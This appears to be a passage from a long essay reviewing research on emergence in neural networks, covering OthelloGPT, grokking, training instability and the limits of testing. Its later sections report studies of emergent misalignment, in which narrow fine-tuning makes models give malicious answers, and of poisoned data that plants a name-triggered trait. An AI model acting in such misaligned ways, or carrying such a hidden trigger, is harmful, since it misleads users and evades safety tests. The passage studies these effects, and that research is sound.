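Krakauer and colleagues also worry that the internal model is less compact than it first appeared. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, presents evidence that the network computes the state of the board with many separate rules, each for a small part of it. One rule is roughly "if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent". The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the mistake.

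The network also seems to check for legal moves pattern by pattern. Othello has 1,036 arrangements of discs that make some move legal, and the researchers found neurons that detected about three-quarters of them almost perfectly. They could not rule out that the network also contains a single short algorithm, but their best guess was that it does not.

Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules by fitting a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to each neuron's activation. In the sixth of the network's eight layers, the trees accounted for at least 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Replacing the well-described neurons with their trees left the network's accuracy high, whereas deleting those neurons reduced it sharply.

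However, the rules explain only part of the network. In a more precise test, Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons that detect one reason why a move is legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in only 7.7% of cases. That was about ten times the rate in a control test, but in most cases some other mechanism maintained the prediction.

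A long list of local rules might count as an algorithm if a short recipe could generate the whole list. One reader of the 2024 report replied that an ordinary program for checking legal moves would also look like a mass of unrelated checks if a parallel computer ran them all at once. Another reader noted that a transformer can't finish computing one board and then use it to compute the next within the same layer. Working through a game move by move can take 60 steps, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so partial guesses may be close to the best it can do.

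The answer depends on what someone wants to predict. The board and the rules of Othello are enough to predict which moves the network will treat as legal, except in about one case in 10,000. Predicting the exceptions probably requires the heuristics. The internal board is therefore a useful coarse-grained variable, even though the mechanism that updates it is untidy.

### A good map that still gives bad directions

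Judging a network only by its behaviour can also make it look less organised than it is. Vafa and others (2024) trained transformers on lists of turns taken by taxis in Manhattan. The most accurate network chose legal turns 99% of the time, but the street map the researchers drew from its routes looked nothing like Manhattan, and they concluded that the network had not recovered the true map.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the same network and found an accurate map. They could read nearly all of its 4,516 intersections from the activations. To test whether the map included streets, they inserted the signal for one intersection, supplied a turn and recorded which intersections' signals grew most. The correct intersection ranked first for 77% of streets and in the top five for 93%. They also found a "goal compass", a signal for the direction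 of the destination. When they removed it, the turns remained legal but the taxi rarely reached distant goals.

The errors came from the way the map was stored. The signals for thousands of intersections overlapped because most of their variation lay in 244 dimensions. On a long ride still far from its destination, the signal for the taxi's true position weakened, and the network could confuse it with the signal for another intersection. Vafa's test produced such situations about 50 times as often as training did, and 8.5% of the rides included an illegal turn. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the interference, the probability of an illegal turn fell by 63% to 90%, depending on the kind of failure.

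A network can therefore contain and use a map without making the lower-level details irrelevant to prediction. The map predicts the taxi's legal moves well under familiar conditions, but predicting where the taxi will go wrong also requires knowing which signals overlap and how strong they are. The map is an effective theory with a limited range, and nobody could have found that limit from the map alone.

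### Grokking on modular arithmetic

Grokking, or delayed generalisation, shows how a simpler description can form during training. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on tables of calculations. Some networks memorised the training examples, did no better than chance on new ones for a long time, and then got almost all of the new ones right. A typical task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113.

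Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm that such a network had learned. It turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. For a clock with p hours and a whole number k, let w = 2πk/p. The network represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and combines two numbers with identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

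It then gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. With p = 113 and k = 1, the correct answer scores 1, but the answer next to it scores 0.998, which is too close to distinguish reliably. Adding the scores for several values of k solves this problem, because different wrong answers score close to 1 for each k. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the transformers in this work used between three and eight such frequencies.

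A network trained to add hours on a 113-hour clock is probably the clearest case of a novel basis. A table of the sums has 12,769 entries, while the network's algorithm needs a few frequencies and a rule for combining them. Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network uses this algorithm by examining its weights and testing the effect of deleting particular frequencies.

The algorithm formed gradually, though. Nanda and colleagues divided training into memorisation, the formation of the rotation algorithm, and a "cleanup" in which the network loses its memorised answers, and they found that all of these changes were continuous. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that noise from the memorised answers at first drowns out the general algorithm. Performance on new sums improves sharply during cleanup, after the necessary parts are in place, so a researcher who used that jump to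 date the new organisation would date it too late.

The delay in grokking is weak evidence of emergence. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression, the kind of simple model that led Krakauer and colleagues to dismiss double descent as evidence of emergence. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on images and language and eliminated it on arithmetic. If the reasoning about double descent is right, it must also apply to grokking, and the case for emergence in modular addition depends on the rotation algorithm.

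The network in that case generalises only to new sums on the same clock, whereas by generalisation Krakauer and colleagues mean success on different kinds of task. The description also may not apply to other networks, because different training settings can produce different circuits for the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* looks for a single abstract algorithm underlying all of these circuits.

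### Syntax and the first words

Language is a harder test, because nobody knows in advance what the right internal variables are. Krakauer and colleagues single out *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, a 2024 study by Chen and others of models that learn to fill in missing words. During training, the loss dropped abruptly at about the time the models acquired an internal structure for syntax, the grammatical relations between words. This structure seemed to allow a simpler description of the network. Krakauer and colleagues call this a candidate for emergence through scaling and compare it to flocking, where many birds produce a collective pattern that takes few variables to describe. It is a better candidate than a jump in a score, because a change inside the network accompanied the abrupt drop.

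In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) looked for something similar in a network with only 3.6 million parameters. They trained it on Shakespeare one character at a time, with five random seeds, and sampled its output during training. They counted a word as correct if it occurred in the training text. About 40% of the way through training, the average length of correct words rose from roughly 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of incorrect words peaked and then fell sharply, but the loss curves showed no such break.

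Hong and Hong's main evidence for a phase transition is a change in the index of dispersion, D, the variance of a count divided by its mean. D is 1 if events occur independently at a constant average rate with no upper limit on the count. They divided the generated text into windows of 21 words and counted the correct words in each. For correct words, D started near 1 and ended below it, while for incorrect words it started below 1 and rose towards it. They interpret this flip as the appearance of order.

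The flip could simply mean that the network was spelling more words correctly. If each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others, the number of correct words in a 21-word window has a mean of 21q and a variance of 21q(1 − q). Dividing the variance by the mean gives D = 1 − q for correct words, and the same calculation gives D = q for incorrect ones. As q rises, D falls from 1 for correct words and rises towards 1 for incorrect words, even though the words remain independent.

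The longer words remain interesting, but a word counts as correct only if all its letters are right, so the exact-match problem from the dispute over benchmark jumps may arise here too. All the measurements come from text the network generated. A researcher could use them to decide when to look inside the network, but they don't identify any coarse-grained variable there.

### Two other views of emergence

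Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, thinks this search for a special sign of emergence is mistaken. Havlík considers neural networks emergent in the same sense as physical and biological systems, because many simple parts interact nonlinearly and the whole acquires abilities that no part has. On this view, jumps, thresholds and unpredictability are only side effects. If developers had only ever trained large models, they would have no small models for comparison, so the 2022 definition of emergent abilities could not apply, but the abilities and their causes would be the same.

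That is a fair objection to defining emergence by model size. But Havlík's own definition covers almost everything a network does, including recalling a memorised answer, since no single neuron can do that either. Bedau found the same problem in the broadest definition of emergence, which counts even the shape of a circle as emergent.

Havlík also makes the stronger claim that there is no satisfactory way, even in principle, to deduce a network's generalisation from a detailed description of its neurons. Grokking is one of Havlík's main examples, but the claim looks weakest there, because Nanda and colleagues examined the weights of a small network and explained why it gets new sums right. Doing the same for models with billions of parameters may still be too difficult in practice, but that would not make it impossible in principle.

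Kim (2024), in *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?*, accepts only weak emergence, in which the parts and their interactions fully determine what the whole does. Kim says a network's emergent property is its capacity to predict numbers, which a single neuron lacks, much as a single brick can't provide shelter. Kim's legal concern is that talk of emergence encourages people to treat AI systems as agents with minds of their own, when lawyers should be tracing the human decisions behind them.

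Kim has good reason to reject new forces, but infers too quickly that whatever the parts determine, they also explain. The weights of a language model completely determine its answer, yet a developer who has all of them may still be unable to explain that answer.

Some observations would distinguish these views. Suppose researchers studied an ability thoroughly and found no small set of internal variables that predicts it, so they could reproduce it only by running the whole network. Havlík would still call the ability emergent, and Kim would call it weakly emergent, but Krakauer and colleagues would not call it emergent. If researchers did find such variables, and changing them changed the behaviour as predicted, Krakauer and colleagues would call the ability emergent. If researchers could also derive the ability from the weights, as with modular addition, that would support Kim's view that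 the parts explain the whole and count against Havlík's view that they can't.

Evidence against Kim would be a network that gave different outputs from the same parameters, input and random numbers, when no account of the hardware or arithmetic could explain the difference. That would be strong emergence, and none of the cases here gives any reason to expect it.

### Capability and doing more with less

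Krakauer and colleagues argue that emergent capabilities would not by themselves make a network intelligent. They define emergent intelligence as using coarse-grained ideas to solve a broad range of problems, modifying them slightly for each one. Their example is the inverse-square law, a single idea that physicists apply to gravity, electric charge, light and sound. A calculator has many efficient methods for arithmetic but can't adapt one into another. They describe intelligence as doing "more with less", so a large collection of calculators, which does "more with more", would not qualify.

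They support this with an experiment on learning. Monkeys and people can learn two sets of associations between symbols by trial and error, and their brains then develop a similar pattern of activity that represents which set applies. A person who hears an explanation can form this pattern in minutes. Krakauer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had demonstrated the equivalent in a language model. Othello-GPT illustrates the contrast, since it was trained on 20 million games to learn rules that a person can pick up from a short explanation. The comparison is not quite fair, because the person already knows about boards, turns and colours, while the network started from random numbers.

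In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) replies that most human thinking would fail this test too. In one classic experiment, people read about a general who split up an army and attacked a fortress from several directions. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The same approach works, by aiming weak rays at the tumour from several directions, but only 3 of 15 people found it when nobody told them that the story was relevant. In another version, everyone solved the problem when told to use the story.

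Human expertise is often just as narrow. Kilov cites studies in which expert accountants had more trouble than novices applying a new tax law, and chess experts lost most of their advantage at remembering positions when the pieces were placed at random. Kilov argues that experts look flexible largely because they have met so many variations before. If such people are intelligent, an AI system made of millions of specialised modules could be too.

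This is a good argument against treating economy as necessary for intelligence. It doesn't show that economy is unimportant, and Kilov accepts that the inverse-square law is a real example of it. Failures of analogy also don't show that people need as much training as a network does.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained small transformers on pairs of Othello-like games with different rules, such as a variant in which trapped discs vanish instead of changing colour. When they edited a network's internal board for one game using a probe trained on the other, the edit worked almost as well as with the game's own probe. The network shared its representation where the games agreed, rather than keeping a separate board for each, and represented them differently mainly where the rules conflicted.

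In another pair, the rules were identical but the researchers scrambled the tokens for the moves. The two internal boards looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical. After a single rotation at each layer, the similarity rose to 0.98, while random data reached only 0.68. This is "more with less" in the sense of reusing one structure for several tasks, but not in the sense of learning from little data, since each network trained on 40 million games.

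Kilov suggests that the framework of Krakauer and colleagues could guide new tests of how many examples a system needs and how well it transfers an idea to another task with little modification. By that standard, a correct proof of a hard theorem is evidence of capability but little evidence of economy. Krakauer and colleagues point out that every elegant algorithm has a brute-force alternative that also works. The proof would be evidence of economy if it took few attempts and little computation, or if the system went on to use its central idea, slightly changed, on other problems. Unfamiliar puzzles are a better test than familiar ones because a system is less likely to have memorised the solutions. But a score that counts only the puzzles solved still measures capability, so a test of economy also has to count the examples, attempts and computation that each solution took, including any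 earlier practice on similar puzzles.

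## How small changes produce large effects in a network

The Othello board and the clock algorithm both depend on the activation function, the nonlinear function that each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. Neither could form in a network that only multiplied its inputs by fixed weights and added the results. An activation function lets a network learn far more than a linear one can, but it also makes training sensitive to tiny changes.

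### What the activation function adds

A common activation function, ReLU, replaces a negative number with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Havlík notes that without a nonlinear function, all of a network's layers would merge into one, however many it had.

A very small network is enough to show this. It takes one number, x, and its first layer has two neurons, which compute 2x − 4 and −x + 5. The second layer adds three times the first result to twice the second. With no activation function, the output is

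3(2x − 4) + 2(−x + 5) = 4x − 2

A single neuron with a weight of 4 and a constant of −2 would give the same outputs. A third layer would only multiply and add again, which would change the 4 and the −2 but still give a straight line. If the two neurons in the first layer apply ReLU, the outputs no longer lie on a straight line.

| x | First neuron's sum | Second neuron's sum | Output without ReLU | Output with ReLU |
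|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 5 | −2 | 10 |
| 1 | −2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 14 | 14 |
| 6 | 8 | −1 | 22 | 24 |
| 7 | 10 | −2 | 26 | 30 |

Without ReLU, raising x by 1 always adds 4 to the output. With ReLU, it subtracts 2 when x is below 2, adds 4 when x is between 2 and 5, and adds 6 when x is above 5. Each neuron contributes one bend to the graph of the output, and a network with enough bends can approximate almost any curve.

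Even with these bends, a tiny change to a weight in a trained network changes the output only slightly. For example, changing the weight of 2 in the first neuron by 10⁻¹⁰ would change the output at x = 6 by less than two billionths. Large effects arise during training, because each step starts from the result of the previous one.

### One weight, changed by less than a billionth

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a 14-layer network to sort small photographs into ten classes. They then trained it again with the same starting values, order of examples and random choices, except that they changed one starting weight by the smallest step the computer could store. Such a change might turn −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313.

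After one pass through the training photographs, the two networks differed in accuracy by 0.18 percentage points. After two passes the gap was 2.33 points, and after three it was 10.42 points, with one network at 41.27% and the other at 30.85%. By 500 passes the gap had almost closed, with the original network at 90.0% and the altered one at 90.12%.

Summers and Dinneen repeated this with 100 networks, changing a different weight each time, and compared them with 100 networks that had completely new starting values. Pairs of networks in the first group disagreed on an average of 10.6% of the test photographs, compared with 10.7% in the second. The spread in accuracy, measured by standard deviation, was 0.21 points in the first group and 0.23 in the second. Changing one weight by a tiny amount therefore produced about as much variation as replacing all of them.

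The same treatment did not change a linear model's answers on any test photograph. Such a model's loss has a single lowest value, which every training run approaches by nearly the same path. Training a network with even one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) can end at many different solutions, and two such networks disagreed on 23.4% of the photographs.

A network's sensitivity to small changes depends heavily on timing. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network at different points in training, nudged one copy's weights, and then trained both copies identically. At the very start, nudging one weight was enough to send the copies to different solutions. Small nudges had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only a nudge about a tenth the size of the starting weights made a measurable difference.

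Summers and Dinneen's results seem to contradict this, since their networks varied nearly as much when they introduced randomness only after 50 of the 500 training passes. But changing the order of the training examples disturbs the network at every later step, whereas Kwok and colleagues disturbed it once. The measurements also differed, since Summers and Dinneen looked at the spread in accuracy, and Kwok and colleagues looked at whether the copies had reached the same solution.

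The title of the 2025 paper refers to the butterfly effect, the idea from meteorology that a tiny disturbance can eventually alter the weather. Havlík treats the one-weight result as a sign that networks resemble chaotic systems like the weather. The resemblance is only partial, because small differences in a chaotic system grow exponentially at first, and Kwok and colleagues found no such growth in the distance between their copies. Havlík also writes that a negligible change to one weight can significantly affect the whole network's behaviour, which is true of a weight before training but generally not of one in a finished model.

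Networks already trained for a long time on another task are usually far more stable. But Kwok and colleagues found that some language models were less stable during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) if their original training had lasted longer. They suspect that these models had fitted their original data too closely.

### Weights, answers and averages

People who cite the one-weight experiment often run together differences in weights, in individual answers and in average performance.

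Networks with different weights can behave identically. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. Kwok and colleagues checked whether their copies differed only in this way. They blended the weights of the two copies in various proportions and found that some blends had a much higher loss than either copy. Reordering the neurons to match did not reduce this loss, so the copies were probably different solutions. A better matching method might still show that some copies differed only in the order of their neurons.

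Equally accurate networks can differ a good deal in their individual answers. Two networks that are each right 90% of the time would disagree on at least 18% of the photographs if their errors were independent. The 14-layer networks disagreed on 10.6%, so they shared many errors, but about one answer in ten still depended on chance.

Average performance is usually stable. In the results of Summers and Dinneen, accuracy barely moves even where many answers change.

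| Network and photographs | Disagreement after a change to one weight | Disagreement when everything random varies | Spread of accuracy after a change to one weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, ten classes | 0% | 5.5% | 0.00 points |
| One hidden layer, ten classes | 23.4% | 24.9% | 0.28 points |
| 14 layers, ten classes | 10.6% | 10.7% | 0.21 points |
| 18 layers, ten classes | 4.7% | 4.8% | 0.13 points |
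| 18 layers, ImageNet (a much larger and harder collection) | 20.6% | 20.7% | 0.09 points |

On ImageNet, two networks gave different answers for a fifth of the photographs, although their accuracy typically varied by only about a tenth of a percentage point. A developer comparing two designs can mostly ignore these differences unless the designs are within a few tenths of a point of each other. The differences matter more to someone whose loan application a network has rejected, because retraining the same network might reverse the decision. Averaging the predictions of several networks reduces the disagreement. Summers and Dinneen found that groups of ten disagreed on only 2.9% of the ten-class photographs, compared with 10.7% for single networks, but a group of ten takes ten times as much computation to train.

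Averages are not always stable, as the two-peaked exam scores reported by Zhao and colleagues showed. *An algorithmic framework for the optimization of deep neural networks architectures* (2023) gives another example. Across 80 seeds, a forecasting network's error reached twice the best result on one dataset and five times the best result on another. These figures somewhat overstate the usual spread, because the search that produced the best result had also optimised the seed.

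### When an improvement makes things worse

Deliberate changes also affect more than their target. In 2015, Google engineers summed up this problem in maintaining machine-learning systems as "changing anything changes everything". In ordinary software, a programmer can often repair one component and leave the rest alone. But training fits a learned component to everything around it, including the faults, so fixing a fault elsewhere can make that component perform worse.

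Suppose a delivery company uses one program to estimate the distance of a trip and a second, trained on past deliveries, to predict how long the trip will take. The first program has a fault and reports 8 km for a 10 km trip. Such trips take 20 minutes, so the second program has learned to allow 2.5 minutes per kilometre. When an engineer fixes the first program, it reports 10 km, and the second predicts 25 minutes for a trip that still takes 20. Every test of the distance program shows an improvement, but customers get worse predictions until somebody retrains the second program.

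The parts of a neural network are much more closely connected than these two programs are, because training adjusts the same parameters for every task. Simon's watchmaker Hora could put down a finished subassembly and trust it to stay as it was, but someone who fine-tunes a language model cannot be sure that its existing abilities and habits will stay the same.

### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

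In 2025 Betley and others fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with deliberate security flaws, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts against the intentions or interests of the people it is supposed to serve. "Emergent" here refers to a broad effect of narrow training that nobody had trained for, not to model size. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that models Betley and others trained on matched control data did not show the effect, which suggests that fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it.

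Other researchers have since found emergent misalignment outside computer code. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it with other kinds of incorrect data and with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of examples to copy. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on several narrow sets of examples, including risky financial advice and bad car maintenance advice. They asked the resulting models up to 1,414 everyday questions, collected 50 or 100 answers to each, and had other language models score the answers.

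The damage varied, with harmlessness scores in one comparison ranging from 73 to 99 (higher scores mean less misalignment). In most cases, models that learned the bad advice more thoroughly, as measured by lower loss on the narrow data, also behaved worse elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues tried different learning-rate schedules to find one that taught the narrow task equally well without the wider damage, but none made a meaningful difference.

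They also fine-tuned models on answers written by people to chemistry questions from an online forum, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to the same questions. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too. Part of the effect may therefore come from fine-tuning itself, which can weaken earlier safety training whatever the new data contain. A misalignment rate is hard to interpret without the rate for a model fine-tuned on good examples of the same kind.

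This kind of fine-tuning pushes behaviour in a consistent direction, unlike a random change to one starting weight. Zhang and colleagues found that the fine-tuning shifted a model's activations in similar ways for the training questions and for unrelated ones. Wang and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning and looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside a network that correspond to something a person can name. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", controlled the misbehaviour most strongly and could be used to predict which models would show it. If so, the broad change has a fairly simple description, which is closer to the coarse-grained variables that Krakauer and colleagues look for than to chaos.

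It is less clear how easily the change can be undone. Wang and colleagues report that a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and tested it on eight harmless questions with 50 answers to each. In their initial results, misalignment rose sharply in the first stage and fell after only 40 examples of safe advice. It then stayed low even when the risky advice returned, as if the model had become resistant to it.

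But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. They reproduced the original finding, so this doesn't refute it, but it shows that a property as superficial as length can determine how a model responds to further training. They also saw no strong change in how the model handled openly harmful requests. The misaligned model mainly gave harmful answers to innocent questions, so a standard test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests could miss the problem.

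The effect of a set of examples can also depend on the rest of the training data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) studied poisoned data, which are examples chosen to give a model an unwanted trait. In one harmless test, the trait was answering in German. Models trained only on the poisoned examples or only on clean ones never did this. A model trained on poisoned examples mixed with many clean ones answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained a certain name, and never otherwise. In a similar experiment with misaligned behaviour, the rate of misaligned answers to prompts with the matching instruction rose from 6.7% to 15.7%.

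Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean data provide a contrast. The name appears in every poisoned example, so training on those alone can't separate the influence of the name from that of the task. Adding clean examples of the same task without the name shows the difference. The effect is strictly nonlinear because two datasets that each do almost nothing have a large effect together. Someone who screened each dataset by training a model on it separately could pass both.

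### Whether excess complexity will block general AI

Susnjak, Mcintosh and colleagues (2026) propose in *Over the Edge of Chaos?* that AI systems may reach a critical level of complexity, beyond which adding more makes their performance level off or become erratic instead of improving. Such a limit could prevent artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across the full range of intellectual work.

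Their evidence comes from a simulation that contains no neural network. In the version that Susnjak and colleagues released in 2024, an imaginary AI system is a list of 2, 5, 10 or 20 benchmark scores between 0 and 1. Each score starts somewhere between 0 and 0.7, and the average of the scores stands for the system's complexity. While that average is below 0.8, the program updates each score by the rule

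new score = old score + gain / (1 + old score)

where the gain is a small random number that is usually positive. Once the average passes 0.8, the rule becomes

new score = old score + random noise

and the noise is as likely to lower a score as to raise it. Progress becomes erratic at 0.8 because the researchers wrote the program that way, and they describe the threshold as arbitrary.

They measured how well an algorithm could detect the switch. It flagged the switch within ten steps in 62.8% of new simulations with 2 benchmarks, and in 95.5% of those with 20. The 2026 version compares this detector with two established methods. These results may help someone monitor a system for sudden instability, but they can't show that real AI systems have a critical threshold.

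The 2026 version also cites the "jagged frontier" of language models, which do very well at some tasks and badly at others that seem no harder. But jaggedness is a difference between tasks at one moment, while the hypothesis predicts that scores will swing up and down over time as a system becomes more capable.

There has been no sign of that since 2024. Models have passed 80% on many benchmarks and kept improving on harder ones, without their performance becoming generally erratic. In 2024, Susnjak and colleagues thought language models were more likely to level off than to become unstable, partly because a model spent the same amount of computation on each token however hard the problem was. Developers have since trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which lets the models spend more computation on harder problems.

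In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained language models to predict patterns from simple grid programs, one-dimensional relatives of the Game of Life. Models trained on patterns of intermediate complexity did best on later tasks. Uniform and repetitive patterns gave worse results, and highly chaotic ones often did too. This is evidence about which data are useful for training, not about a limit on the model's complexity.

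The experiments of Summers and Dinneen are more relevant to the model itself, and their results suggest the opposite. When they widened their 14-layer network from an eighth of its normal width to eight times its normal width, the disagreement caused by changing one weight fell from 38% to 3.8%, and the spread of accuracy fell from 0.66 points to 0.11. The wider networks were also more accurate, so it is hard to say whether width or accuracy made them more stable. These were small image classifiers, and a threshold could still exist at some much larger size, but nobody has produced evidence of one.

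In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that general AI is mathematically impossible because human intelligence belongs to complex systems whose behaviour no model we can build will capture. They dismiss rapidly rising benchmark scores as counterevidence, arguing that test questions leak into training data, many tests have flaws and developers optimise for them.

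Those problems with benchmarks are real and can inflate scores. But AI systems have now correctly solved mathematical problems that nobody had solved before, and benchmark flaws can't explain those solutions because there was no answer to leak. The impossibility argument also seems to require too much of a model. People act intelligently in markets, conversations and bad weather without being able to predict any of them exactly, so a machine might too.

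## How the number of cases to check outgrows any test

A language model has a fixed number of parameters, a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length, so its variables are finite, although people who doubt that anyone can test an AI system properly often call them limitless. In principle, somebody could list every prompt the model can receive. The list would be far too long to work through, though this matters less for some purposes than for others.

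### Parameters, inputs and interactions

A language model has billions of parameters, and a computer can read them all quickly. They are the same for every user, so adding more doesn't by itself increase the number of cases to check.

The number of possible inputs is far larger. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000 prompts of one token, 10 billion of two tokens, and

100,000^20 = 10^100

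prompts of twenty tokens, about the length of a sentence. A computer that checked a billion prompts a second would need 10^91 seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but leaving out the gibberish doesn't solve the problem. Even if only ten tokens made sense at each point, there would be 10^20 prompts, and the same computer would need about 3,000 years.

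In a combinatorial explosion, the number of possible combinations grows far faster than the number of items combined. This affects ordinary software too. A program with 50 on-off settings has 2^50 configurations, or about 10^15. Testing them all at a thousand per second would take about 36,000 years.

The interaction order of an effect is the number of factors that must be considered together to explain it. A prompt of 100 words contains 4,950 pairs of words, about 75 million groups of five, and roughly 10^30 groups of any size. If the effects of the words simply added up, a tester could study the 100 words one at a time. But because a network is nonlinear, some effects depend on groups of words, and the size of those groups largely determines how much work a tester can save.

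### What a clean test record proves

Since nobody can check every prompt, testers check a sample. Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of its uses, and each test is an independent random draw from those uses. The chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

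The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. A million clean tests therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the model fails in fewer than 3 uses per million. The true rate may be zero, but the tests don't rule out a rate that would produce about 3,000 failures in a billion uses. To lower the bound to one failure in a billion uses, a developer would need three billion clean tests.

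Real tests usually provide weaker evidence than the formula implies. If a developer creates a million tests by rewording 1,000 prompts, and the model responds to all rewordings of a prompt in the same way, the developer has closer to 1,000 independent tests. If the grader misses half of all failures, the bound doubles. A clean record also applies only to the version tested, because further training can change answers that nobody meant to change.

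The bound can fail when real use differs from the tests. Suppose all of a model's failures occur on one kind of request, which makes up one in 10,000 tests but one in 100 real uses. These requests are 100 times as common in real use, so the bound after a million clean tests is 300 failures per million uses instead of 3. If the tests contain no such requests, they set no limit on how often the model fails on them, and it could fail 10 million times in a billion uses.

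Attackers make the difference as large as they can, because they search for prompts that cause failures and then reuse them. The risk from an attacker depends mostly on how long it takes to find such a prompt, and hardly at all on how rare these prompts are in ordinary use.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Testers can learn more from each prompt if they measure how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to a given prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. A language model picks tokens partly at random, so it may refuse a prompt 9,999 times in 10,000 and comply once. An ordinary test would almost certainly record that prompt as safe.

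Jones and colleagues fit a trend to the scores of the ten riskiest prompts in a sample. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. They found that −log Q(n) roughly follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in n shrinks −log Q(n) by about the same factor. In an invented example, Q(100) is 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴, so the size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. Two more tenfold increases in n reduce it to 2.7 and then 1.8, which gives a forecast of about 0.2% for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000.

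One test of the forecasting method used prompts that asked Claude models how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all sample sizes and models, that figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Low forecasts are the more dangerous error because they falsely reassure developers.

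Small risks also add up. If prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the chance of at least one bad answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

A million prompts with a one-in-a-million risk each give a 63% chance of at least one bad answer, although no single prompt looks dangerous.

These forecasts extended to at most a thousand times the sample size, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion uses is a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue that far, but they had no practical way to check. Most of their experiments also measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes less computation than the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller experiment, they looked for a key word anywhere in the answer. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the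 time.

The method gets around the 3/n limit, but the prompts in the sample and in the simulated deployment came from the same source, so it still assumes that real use resembles the test. Attackers who adapt to the model would break that assumption.

### Covering every pair of settings

Testers can also choose cases so that each one covers many combinations at once. A covering array is a list of tests in which every combination of values for any two settings appears at least once. Some arrays do the same for any three or more settings. With 50 on-off settings, nine tests are enough to cover all 4,900 pairwise combinations, which come from 1,225 pairs with four combinations of values each.

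In the first test, every setting is off, which covers "both off" for every pair. For the other eight tests, the tester gives each setting its own pattern of five ons and three offs. There are 56 such patterns, enough for all 50 settings. Each setting is on in five of the eight tests, so any two settings are both on in at least two of them. Since their patterns differ but contain the same number of ons, each setting is also on in some test where the other is off.

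Larger groups need more tests, but still very few compared with 10^15.

| Settings considered together | Combinations to cover | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,900 | 9 |
| 3 | 156,800 | at most 90 |
| 4 | 3.7 million | at most 235 |
| 5 | 68 million | at most 570 |
| 6 | 1 billion | at most 1,320 |
| All 50 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 1.1 × 10^15 |

The "at most" figures come from supposing that a coin toss decides each setting in each test. With 90 such tests, the expected number of missing three-way combinations is below one, so at least one set of 90 tests misses none. A careful design can cover every three-way combination in fewer tests.

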